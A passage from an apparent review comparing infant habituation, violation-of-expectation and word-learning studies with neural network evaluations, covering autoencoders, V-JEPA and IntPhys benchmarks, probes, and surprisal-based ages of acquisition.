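| | 12 dogs | 72.7% | Yes |
| Separate ranges | 12 cats | 61.3% | Yes |
| | 12 dogs | 63.0% | Yes |

The 2004 experiments are the best evidence for the model, because changing the photographs changed the infants' preferences in the predicted direction. Ten adults sorted the new photographs into cats and dogs almost perfectly, so the animals were still easy to recognise. In the set with separate ranges, the dogs still varied more than the cats, so greater variety alone probably does not cause the asymmetry.

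The infants did what the model predicted at each test, but their results are poor evidence that dogs interfere with cats more than the reverse. Their preference fell by about 10 percentage points in the group that saw cats first and by about 7 in the group that saw dogs first. The only significant effect in the main analysis amounts to a fall across both groups combined.

Several predictions also require infants to show no preference, which is hard to establish with small groups. With 12 infants, 56.1% counted as no preference, while 57.0% counted as a preference with 24. For the reversed photographs, the significant difference between the two groups of infants is better evidence of the asymmetry.

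Another mismatch is that training reduces a network's error, but the infants' looking fell significantly over the first phase only in the interference experiment. French and colleagues suggest that the variety of the photographs held the infants' attention. The model therefore has more support as an account of what infants prefer after exposure than of how their looking declines.

The results also don't show that infants have a concept of a cat. Gauker (2005) argues in *On the Evidence for Prelinguistic Concepts* that Quinn's looking-time results can be explained by infants perceiving some things as more alike than others. The autoencoder fits this explanation well, since its only inputs are measurements of surface features. French and colleagues also think the infants were mostly responding to the photographs they had just seen, but allow that the infants might have had relevant knowledge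 and failed to use it.

### Speech sounds

Infants can also get worse at a habituation task as they grow older. Stager and Werker (1997) showed infants an object while playing a made-up word, "bih", until the infants habituated, then changed only the word, to "dih". Eight-month-olds looked longer after the change, but 14-month-olds did not. The older infants did react to the same change when a checkerboard replaced the object, so they could hear the difference. They also reacted to a larger change, from "lif" to "neem". Stager and Werker concluded that the older infants were trying to learn what the words meant and so listened less closely to how they sounded.

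Schafer and Mareschal (2001), in *Modeling Infant Speech Sound Discrimination Using Simple Associative Networks*, produced a similar pattern with a learning rule that stays the same throughout. They trained autoencoders on 240 pairs of invented words and objects. "Younger" networks had 1,000 trials of this and "older" ones had 10,000. Each network then had 100 trials with one word and object, after which the researchers changed the word and calculated:

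novelty preference = (error on the changed pair − error on the habituated pair) / (error on the changed pair + error on the habituated pair)

With errors of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the novelty preference is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. Schafer and Mareschal assumed that an infant reacts only if the preference is above 20%. On this assumption, the younger networks reacted to both changes of word and the older ones only to the change from "lif" to "neem". That change altered five of the ones and zeros that coded the word, while the change from "bih" to "dih" altered one.

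As with the balance scale, a shift in behaviour does not necessarily mean that the learner has started to work in a new way. But the match depends on the threshold, and Schafer and Mareschal acknowledge that a threshold of 45% would not have produced it at the same two ages.

The networks also differ from infants in how quickly they habituate. Only 4 of 20 older networks learned the "bih" pair well enough within the 100 trials, compared with 13 of 20 younger ones. In contrast, older infants' looking declines faster than younger infants', according to *Connecting the Dots*, a paper on how children's visual abilities develop. Schafer and Mareschal point out that most such evidence comes from purely visual tasks, so it may not apply when infants also hear a word. The model also fails to match older children, who can tell the two words apart again by 20 months, because networks with 50,000 trials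 were still below the threshold. Schafer and Mareschal claim only that another explanation is possible, and the model does show that.

### Mental rotation

Researchers can also use networks to test whether an infant needs a particular ability to pass a habituation test. Mental rotation, for example, means imagining an object turning step by step from one position to another. In a common test, infants habituate to a block figure turning back and forth through 240 degrees. They then see either the same figure or its mirror image turning through the remaining 120 degrees. If they look at the two for different lengths of time, researchers infer that the infants mentally rotated the original. Studies have reported this in infants as young as three months.

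In *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, Aubret and Triesch (2025) question the inference. Their network had learned, from 219,188 videos of real objects, to represent different views of an object in similar ways. It could not rotate anything step by step. They gave it views of a block figure covering 180 degrees, then checked whether new views of the figure were more similar to those views than new views of its mirror image were.

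The network generally picked out the original when the old and new angles differed by at most 20 degrees, a range that covers the usual infant tests. It did so only when the researchers compared the closest pair of views, and failed when they averaged the similarity over all pairs. Aubret and Triesch think the closest-pair rule fits the infant results better, but they know of no separate evidence that infants use it.

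At larger gaps, the mirror image became more similar to the old views than the original was, and even a direct comparison of pixels gave a similar trend. In a 2018 study by Gerhard and Schwarzer, infants looked longer at the mirror image when the gap was 1 degree and longer at the original when it was 54 degrees. Gerhard and Schwarzer inferred that the infants had switched to preferring what was familiar. Aubret and Triesch suggest that the original may instead have looked newer than the mirror image at the larger gap.

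Researchers still know little about when infants prefer familiar things. In an influential model by Hunter and Ames, the preference depends on the infant's age, the complexity of the stimulus and the time available to learn about it. *ManyBabies 5* is the ManyBabies consortium's plan for a large study to test that model.

Aubret and Triesch don't rule out mental rotation in infants. They recommend testing it with block figures and gaps of more than 20 degrees, where simple comparison fails.

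### Can a frozen model habituate?

Aubret and Triesch kept their network's weights fixed during the test, so it did not learn, and they stored its representations of the old views for comparison. This is enough to show whether comparing views could solve the task, but the network has no response that declines from one trial to the next.

The same limit applies to today's large models, which researchers usually test with their weights fixed. Any decline in a model's response has to come from further training or from its context, which is the earlier material it processes along with the current input.

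A researcher could extend the autoencoder method to a larger model by training a copy of it, taking a gradient step after each exposure, and then measuring the error on something new. The speed at which the error falls would reveal little about the model, because it depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps, which the researcher sets. The researcher would learn more from seeing which new stimuli still produced a large error.

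A language model's surprisal can fall as a sentence repeats in a prompt, even if its weights don't change, because the model can use the earlier copies to predict the later ones. A rise in surprisal when the sentence changes would correspond to dishabituation. Shah and colleagues note that surprisal differs substantially between models, and that estimates from a model's middle layers sometimes match human responses better than those from its final layer. A habituation test would therefore need to compare each model's surprisal with its own earlier values and specify which layer was used to estimate it.

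Whether such a decline counts as habituation depends on the definition. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) treats the typical features of habituation as requirements for any system, living or artificial. It shows that a system cannot habituate if it follows the same rule at all times and its response to two combined inputs is always the sum of its responses to each one alone. This result does not apply to large language models, because they do not meet both conditions.

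The review also finds that models of habituation share fading memory, meaning that the influence of past inputs dies away. Language models fit this description less well. An animal's habituated response typically recovers after a rest, but a pause has no effect on a standard language model's context. Clearing the context makes the response recover immediately and completely.

Even so, context may match what the infants were doing more closely than further training does. Mareschal and colleagues present their autoencoder as a model of short-term visual memory, although it stores that memory in its weights. *Temporal Dependency and the Structure of Early Looking* describes other models of infant looking that simulate habituation through links between perception and working memory.

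The cats-then-dogs experiment could help separate the two routes in a large model that accepts images. Further training on dogs might overwrite what the model learned about the cats, whereas a model with every photograph in its context would still have the cat photographs available. Few if any studies published in 2025 or 2026 seem to include a full habituation experiment on a large model by either route.

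## Violation-of-expectation tests of video models

A frozen model cannot habituate by learning, but researchers can still give it a violation-of-expectation test. They have tested many video models this way since 2018. The scores vary widely, and researchers still disagree about whether a larger error on an impossible event reflects anything the model has learned about objects.

### The infant procedure and its controls

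In experiments like the drawbridge study, the observers who record how long infants look do not know which event is showing. Researchers also run controls to test other explanations for why infants look longer.

One kind of control removes what makes the event impossible but keeps the motion the same, as Baillargeon and colleagues did when they moved the box out of the screen's path. Another shows infants how the event could happen. In 1987 Baillargeon and Marcia Graber showed infants of five and a half months a toy rabbit that went behind a screen with a window in its upper half and came out at the other end. A tall rabbit should have appeared in the window on the way. Infants looked longer when it didn't than when a short rabbit stayed out of sight. But the difference disappeared in infants who had first seen two rabbits, one at each end of the screen. Both groups watched the same test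 events, so the events' appearance alone can't explain why only one group looked longer at the tall rabbit's trip.

### From looking time to a surprise score

The machine version also starts with a matched pair, in this case two videos that are the same until something impossible happens in one of them. The researcher gives the model a few frames, known as the context, and records its prediction error on the frames that come next. The researcher then moves the context forward slightly and repeats the process until the video ends. The average error is the video's surprise score, and the result for the pair is:

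relative surprise = average error on the impossible video − average error on the possible video

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and, in the impossible video, fails to come out at the third moment:

| Video | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Impossible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The relative surprise is 0.03. Any positive value counts as correct, so a model that responds at random gets 50% of pairs right.

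Comparing videos in pairs matters because some videos are harder to predict than others. A possible video with a lot of movement can easily produce more prediction error than an impossible one in which little happens. Judging each video on its own is therefore a harder test, and it is the one researchers usually give people.

### IntPhys and PLATO

Ronan Riochet and colleagues released IntPhys, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2018. It uses simple computer-generated scenes in sets of four clips, two possible and two impossible. In an object-permanence set, one possible clip might show a single object and the other might show two. The impossible clips join the start of each possible clip to the end of the other, so that one object becomes two behind a screen, or two become one. Because the possible and impossible clips contain the same frames, no single frame is enough to tell them apart.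 Riochet and colleagues tested networks that predicted future images, and these mostly did poorly.

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues had more success with PLATO, a network that represents each object separately. They borrowed this approach from developmental psychology, where some theorists think infants divide a scene into objects and keep track of each one. PLATO's error was higher on the impossible videos than on the possible ones in 66% to 89% of tests, depending on the concept. A comparison network that represented the whole scene at once was close to chance on three of the five concepts. PLATO showed the effect after training on as little as 28 hours of simulated video.

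But the researchers gave PLATO the outline of every object in every frame and labeled each outline with its object. This is much of what a believer in innate knowledge would want to build into a model.

### V-JEPA

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from ordinary videos without outlines. During training, the program hides parts of each video, and the model learns to predict a description of those parts rather than their pixels. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers that describe it, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the description of the hidden parts. The description can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind. V-JEPA's prediction error is the distance between the predicted description and the encoder's description of what actually happened.

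Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys. It scored 66% on GRASP, a simulated benchmark that covers more concepts, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses videos of real objects.

They also tested 20 untrained networks with random weights, because a benchmark can contain cues that favour the right answer in any network. The untrained networks scored 58% on GRASP's tests of support, for example. The table compares their averages with those of five trained networks, which were smaller than the one that scored 98%.

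| Concept | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Support (unsupported objects fall off a platform) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training V-JEPA produced no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The two InfLevel failures are not very informative. Those tests depend on an earlier demonstration of the objects, which V-JEPA could not have used because it processes only a few seconds of video at a time. The failure on solidity in GRASP is more informative, and solidity is what the drawbridge experiment tests. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model's low frame rate or the rarity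 of collisions in its training videos.

One reason to treat the 98% with some caution is that Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best score for each concept. This may not matter much, since *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports 84.2% on IntPhys for the later V-JEPA 2 with a fixed context, compared with 87.2% for the best of several runs. On GRASP, however, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA with a fixed context of two frames. Garrido and colleagues found only a modest drop with that context, so the two papers may have used different versions of the model or averaged the concepts differently.

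Second, *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that the way IntPhys joins its clips leaves a trace in the video, which gives models a shortcut unrelated to physics. The paper introduces a repaired version with the same 6,480 pairs and treats only scores on that version as evidence about physics. V-JEPA's 98% score came from the unrepaired videos, and it isn't clear how much the shortcut contributed.

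### Harder videos and newer models

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, replaced the simple scenes with realistic ones that have shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many clips, a moving camera. They kept the sets of four but changed the design so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight down a path if the path is clear, but not if a brick obstacle blocks it. Objects also stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

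| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

The drop is worse than it looks because each model's score is its best from several settings. People also took the harder test, rating one video at a time.

Bordes and colleagues think memory is an important part of the problem. Camera movement can't fully explain the poor results, because the models did badly even when the camera stayed still. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) avoids the memory problem with a test that needs only two frames and covers concepts such as support and the transfer of force. Simple right-or-wrong scores on this test were close to ceiling. The test leaves out object permanence because of the memory it demands, so the results don't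 show whether better memory would fix the models' poor performance on IntPhys 2.

Garrido and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with general-purpose models that answer in words, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored close to chance. That comparison is now out of date. *Predicting Sight and Sound* quotes scores on IntPhys 2 of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in a harder setting without pairs. The specialised video models in the same paper all still scored near chance, including the one that did best on the repaired IntPhys.

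As of late 2026, the models that best spot impossible events answer in words and were not built to predict video. Their answers are a different kind of evidence from prediction error. A model that has read a great deal of text could reason that objects don't vanish, as an adult would, so a correct answer tells us little about what can be learned from watching. These models also still score well below the 96% that people achieved.

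### Training on what infants see

V-JEPA's usual training videos include a lot of cooking tutorials and sport. What infants see is quite different, and perhaps better for learning about objects. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* by training V-JEPA on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

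The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that video alone may not be enough, whatever its amount or kind, and that a learner may also need to act on objects and connect its own movements with what it sees.

This might be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. If every model scores at chance, the benchmark can't show whether one kind of training video is better than another. Su and colleagues also point out that 472 hours is much less than a child sees.

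Easier tests do separate the models. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used PLATO's test videos and found that the SAYCam model got about 80% of the continuity pairs right on the usual score. They also trained a V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera video from children aged 6 to 36 months, and followed it across checkpoints. By the end of training it was still near 50% on PLATO's test videos, and it reached only the mid-50s on IntPhys. The much larger V-JEPA models did better, but they had also trained on far more video, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a child's viewpoint either. (Head-camera video has been more useful for teaching networks words.)

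### Expectations about agents

Infants also have expectations about what other people will do. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for these expectations with animations of simple shapes that move around a grid. In one task, a shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects change places. A viewer who thinks the shape wants that object should expect the shape to follow it to its new position, and should be surprised if the shape goes to the old position instead.

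In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues gave the benchmark to 11-month-olds and to neural networks. The infants expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than places, and to take efficient routes to them. The networks did not match these expectations. This study provides a better comparison with infants than IntPhys 2 does, because the human scores on IntPhys 2 came from people who could follow written instructions. But the networks are now old, so we can infer little about current models from their failure.

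### Does more error mean the event broke a rule?

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the extra error on impossible videos reflects something the model has learned about physics. Three studies from 2026 test that assumption in different ways.

The first question is whether unusual motion could explain the error. An object that teleports breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves in a way that rarely occurs in ordinary video. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) separated the two by flipping videos or playing them backwards, which preserves the statistics of the motion. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact, but turning a video upside down or reversing it makes falling objects rise.

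On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise increased for upside-down and reversed videos but not for left-right flips, as it should if the model had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, its surprise increased only for the left-right flips, which break no physical law. The work is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much weight to give each result. But if V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys because it had learned physics, mirroring a video should not increase its surprise.

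A more direct test comes from Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible on the platform and impossible over the opening, while falling is the reverse. They made 256 versions of the scene and measured the error of V-JEPA 2:

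| What is under the ball | The ball stops | The ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whatever was underneath it. In each setting, V-JEPA 2 received the same first frames before both endings, so it made the same prediction for both, which was closer to a ball that keeps falling. A researcher who tested only the setting with an opening under the ball would have concluded that the model expects unsupported objects to fall.

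Hristov and colleagues also tried to use the error to detect impossible videos. They chose a single threshold from separate scenes and labelled any video with a higher error impossible. The labels were 81% accurate for the opening and 27% accurate for the platform, and every physically possible video of a ball landing on the platform was labelled impossible. V-JEPA 2 therefore failed the same type of control that Baillargeon used with the drawbridge, though the experiment covers only one kind of scene and the model might do better on others.

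Other changes with no bearing on physics also affected the error. In a smaller V-JEPA 2, replacing a video with a single repeated frame tended to raise the error, even though a still image can't break a law of motion. Shifting the colours throughout a video lowered it. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model gives higher surprise when an object teleports. Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also rises when an object changes colour, and that the size of the rise depends on the new colour. An abrupt colour change is itself odd, so some response to it is reasonable, but the score doesn't distinguish it from teleportation.

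### Where in the video the error occurs

The usual score averages error over the whole frame, although the impossible event may take up only a small part of it. Suppose a frame has 100 patches. In the four where an object has vanished, the impossible video produces 0.5 more error than the possible one. In the other 96 it produces 0.03 less. The average difference is

(4 × 0.5 − 96 × 0.03) / 100 = −0.0088

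and the model gets the pair wrong, even though its error was highest exactly where it should have been. The opposite can happen too, with irrelevant error in the background producing a correct answer.

Xu and Cai looked for both. They marked the patches where the objects in the two videos differ and calculated a local score from those patches alone, in addition to the usual global score. These are the results for 150 pairs at an early checkpoint of their BabyView model:

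| | Global score right | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score right | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The global score is right for 47 + 19 = 66 pairs, or 44%, and the local score is right for 47 + 24 = 71 pairs, or 47%. They differ on 24 + 19 = 43 pairs, or 28.7%.

With 150 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 42% and 58%, so both results are consistent with guessing. The table therefore shows that the two scores can disagree, but not that local scoring reveals knowledge that global scoring misses. Agreement doesn't indicate knowledge either. It was about 89% before any training, fell to about 59% at step 12,000 and returned to about 89% at the final checkpoint, when accuracy was still near 50%.

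Among the models that scored above chance on continuity, the SAYCam model fell from 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the error in the relevant patches, so most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the video. The large V-JEPA trained on online video rose from 68% to 73%, so its error was in roughly the right place. Checking where the error occurs can therefore catch a false success. It would not catch the problem that Hristov and colleagues found, because a ball that stops produces error in the right place whether or not it should have stopped.

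### The same dispute over infants

Psychologists have debated perceptual explanations of infants' looking for decades. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues reported that infants of five and a half months looked longer at the drawbridge's full swing whether or not a box was in the way. They suggested that infants just like to watch more movement. Hristov and colleagues found a very similar pattern in V-JEPA 2, where the kind of motion mattered and the obstacle didn't. The difference is that infants in Baillargeon's own control, with the box out of the path, did not look longer at the full swing.

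Another suggestion was that the habituation trials create the effect. An infant who has not fully habituated may still prefer what is familiar, and in the drawbridge experiment the familiar motion is the impossible one. In 2004 Su-hua Wang and colleagues replied with experiments that had no habituation trials. Four-month-olds still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen.

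Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon review these challenges and defend the method, drawing on brain measures and other behaviour as well as looking time. In a well-known 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, for example, 11-month-olds who had seen a ball apparently pass through a wall tended to bang the ball, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. A general preference for movement or novelty doesn't explain why infants would test the particular property the ball had seemed to lack.

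Infant researchers have also faced the averaging problem. Xu and Cai cite a 2016 study by Yeung, Denison and Johnson in which infants' looking at particular regions revealed a response to unexpected events that their total looking time did not show. Moment-to-moment measurements of pupil size can also reveal such responses.

The case that infants reason about hidden objects rests on several measures and on controls that rule out specific alternative explanations, although this evidence does not prove that they do so in every experiment that claims it. The case for V-JEPA rests mostly on one measure, and the model has failed some of the controls.

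### Other ways to get an answer from a model

A model with a poor surprise score may still contain information about physics. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activity. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used probes to sort possible from impossible videos in IntPhys and InfLevel, one video at a time. A probe on the video generator WAN averaged 81%, and one on V-JEPA 2 averaged 71%.

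The choice of probe makes a large difference to the results. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) scored sets of four videos from IntPhys 2, and counted a set as correct only if both possible videos ranked above both impossible ones. Random ranking would succeed one time in six. The simplest probe got 31% of sets right with VideoMAE and 39% with V-JEPA 2. A more powerful probe that could follow events over time got 74% with VideoMAE and 66% with V-JEPA 2.

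Unlike an infant or a model in a surprise test, a probe is trained on labeled examples, so some of the measured skill may belong to the probe rather than the model. Punzo and colleagues also stress that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can extract from it.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 11 video generators to show what happens next. Each test had two nearly identical starting images with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just short of the tipping point at a table's edge and the same box just past it. The best generator got both outcomes right for 18% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because a generator that shows the same outcome for both images always gets one wrong. When the prompt included the correct outcome, the best score rose to 74%, so drawing the event was not the main difficulty.

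Video generators can evidently carry information that helps a probe recognise impossible events and still fail to produce the right event. Infants show a loosely similar gap, usually attributed to task demands, in that they react to impossible events months before they will search for a hidden toy. Another possible explanation for the generators' results is that the probes are detecting something simpler than physics.

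### What this means for innate knowledge

The core knowledge hypothesis holds that humans have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, numbers and other basic features of the world. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA challenges the idea that such knowledge has to be built in. Their best evidence is that networks with the same design but random weights stay near chance on IntPhys, so training must produce most of the effect. V-JEPA also learned without the object outlines that PLATO needed.

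If the scores reflect knowledge of objects, a learner can acquire some of that knowledge from video alone. The 2026 controls give serious reason to doubt that the scores do reflect it, especially on IntPhys, where V-JEPA had its best result.

Even if we accept the scores, they don't show that infants learn in this way. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA could still get over 70% on each IntPhys concept when its training set contained only 128 hours of different videos. An infant could see that much in a few weeks, but the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, because they kept the total amount of training the same, at the equivalent of 30 years of video. Infants already look longer at some violations of continuity at two and a half months. V-JEPA also had an advantage of its own, because its designers chose a network and a training task that suit video.

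V-JEPA may have trouble with solidity because knowledge of solidity has to be innate, or because learning it takes a longer memory, more collisions in the training videos or the chance to push things around. Its failures therefore don't show that knowledge of solidity must be innate. Su and colleagues favour the last explanation, the lack of a chance to push things around. A five-month-old has already spent months touching objects and finding that hands don't go through them.

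## Longitudinal studies of word and grammar learning

Researchers gave most of the video models violation-of-expectation tests only after training had finished. Longitudinal studies test a network repeatedly during training, so they can also show the order in which its abilities appear and the errors it makes as it learns. Researchers have run these studies most often on language, because parents and psychologists have kept detailed records of when children start to use particular words and sentences.

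### The past-tense network

Children learning English often say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and later go back to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers. A common explanation is that children memorise "went", then discover a rule for adding "-ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions.

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that followed a similar curve without containing a rule. The network took the sounds of a verb's stem as input and produced the sounds of its past tense. It coded each word as a set of overlapping three-sound sequences, so verbs that sound alike shared many connections.

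Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and later added 410 more, most of them regular. With only ten verbs, the network could learn each past tense more or less separately. Training on the new verbs then shifted the shared connections towards adding "-ed", so the network got some irregular verbs wrong until further training corrected the errors.

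Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that this sudden change in vocabulary had produced the curve. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, recount Pinker and Prince's evidence that children experience no such change. The ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant, and children's own early vocabulary isn't skewed towards irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network preferred the right past tense for only about 67% of verbs, and it made errors that children rarely make, such as "ated".

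If the training data change partway through a longitudinal study of a network, a dip in performance may come from the new data and reveal little about how the network learns.

The U-shaped curve in children is also shallower than usually described. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) cites work by Gary Marcus and colleagues in which children made errors like "goed" less than 10% of the time, even at the bottom of the curve. In 1991 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman argued that individual irregular verbs switch between right and wrong forms at different times, rather than all dipping together.

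Kirov and Cotterell found this kind of switching in a more modern network trained on the same roughly 3,200 verbs in every epoch. Its past tense for "cling" was "clinged" at epoch 5, "clung" at epoch 11, "clinged" again at epochs 14 and 21, and reliably "clung" only from epoch 40. It got about 99% of unfamiliar regular verbs right, and its errors on unfamiliar irregular verbs were all regularized forms like "throwed". A network can therefore make childlike errors without a change in vocabulary. But not every irregular verb switched back and forth, and accuracy on irregular verbs as a whole did not show a clear U, the pattern that the 1986 model was built to explain.

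The two sides also disagreed about how suddenly children learn the regular past tense. McClelland and Patterson argued in a later reply that a rule should appear suddenly, while a network should learn gradually, as children do. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear which side had won, although the network approach's emphasis on the statistics of language had spread widely.

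### Measuring when a network learns a word

Language models don't speak their first words, so researchers need another way to decide when a model has learned one. The usual method comes from Chang and Bergen, in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), and has four steps:

1. Collect sentences that contain the word and that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the word's average surprisal in those sentences at each of many checkpoints.
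3. Fit a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the results.
4. Find the point at which the curve crosses a cut-off, and call this the word's age of acquisition.

The curve has the form

surprisal = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^((x − midpoint) / scale))

where x is the logarithm of the amount of training. A smaller scale gives a steeper curve. Chang and Bergen set the cut-off halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. For example, a model that guesses at random among 32,768 tokens has a surprisal of 15 bits. If its surprisal for "walk" eventually falls to 5 bits, the cut-off is 10 bits. If the curve crosses 10 bits at step 1,000, that step is the age of acquisition for "walk".

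Researchers treat a word as learned by children at the age when half of them say it. The data come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Wordbank, a public database, collects the results.

Chang and Bergen followed 611 checklist words through the training of four models on books and Wikipedia. GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, predicted each word from the words before it. BERT and a second LSTM also used the words after it. The order in which the models learned the words differed from children's in several ways:

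| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Learned earlier | Learned earlier |
| More concrete | Learned earlier | No significant effect |
| More letters | Learned later | Learned earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Learned later | Learned later, except in the one-directional LSTM |
| Noun | Learned before verbs and adjectives | Learned after them in GPT-2 and the one-directional LSTM |

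Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, but only about 1% in children. Frequency has a clearer effect on children after controlling for the type of word, because they learn function words such as "the" late even though they hear them constantly. Chang and Bergen argue that children's early grasp of concrete nouns must depend on something besides the statistics of text, such as seeing and handling objects.

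The measure may explain some of this difference. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) points out that surprisal is almost exactly what training reduces, and that a familiar word like "dog" can be surprising in some sentences. It instead tests whether models can tell real words from invented ones. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, add that a learner should also know where a word doesn't belong, which Chang and Bergen's method doesn't test.

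Ficarra and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on three collections of text, one of which was child-directed speech, and tried nine measures of when the models acquired words. None of the measures gave ages of acquisition that had a correlation stronger than 0.31 with children's. The mismatch is therefore not specific to Chang and Bergen's measure, although all nine rely on the probabilities that a model gives to words.

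Ficarra and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Eva Portelance and colleagues found that a trained model's final surprisal helps predict when children learn a word. But a word can be hard for both the model and children even if they learn words in different orders. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) also warns against assuming that surprisal will predict word learning just because it predicts adult reading, since learning a word takes many encounters.

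Models trained on text also receive words already separated, while infants have to find them in continuous speech. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) describes work by Marvin Lavechin and colleagues on networks that learned from 50 to 3,200 hours of audiobooks, meant to represent up to three years of listening. The networks quickly learned to tell speech sounds apart, with 75% accuracy after 50 hours and 81% after 3,200. They reached only about 63% accuracy at choosing a real word over a similar invented one, such as "camp" over "pamp", where guessing would give 50%.

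Researchers still use surprisal curves despite the criticisms. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) applies them to a model that is given the scene before and after an action and then predicts the words that describe the action.

### Frank's accelerating accumulator

Ages of acquisition show the order of learning but not its speed. Children's vocabularies grow slowly at first and then quickly, which could happen even if children don't become better learners. They may make steady progress on many words at once and finish learning them at about the same time.

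In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) uses repeated checklists to argue that children become better learners. The data cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, whose parents completed the checklist at least three times. Repeated checklists are essential because a single one can't distinguish a child who learns efficiently throughout from one who has recently sped up.

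Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it. A fuller bucket makes the child more likely to say the word:

log-odds of saying the word = ability − difficulty

ability = baseline + κ × log(age / 18) + log(365)

The odds are the probability that the child says the word divided by the probability that she doesn't. Age is in months, and 365 is roughly the number of waking hours in a month. Each word has its own difficulty, and each child has her own baseline and exponent, κ. If κ is 1, the odds rise in proportion to age, and therefore to the total speech heard. Frank calls this a pure accumulator. If κ is above 1, the odds rise faster, which Frank interprets as later experience counting for more.

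Between 18 and 24 months, the odds that a child says a given word multiply by (24 / 18)^κ, which is 1.33 when κ is 1 and about 21 when κ is 10.6. A child with a 5% chance of saying a word at 18 months would have a 6.6% chance at 24 months with the lower exponent and a 53% chance with the higher one.

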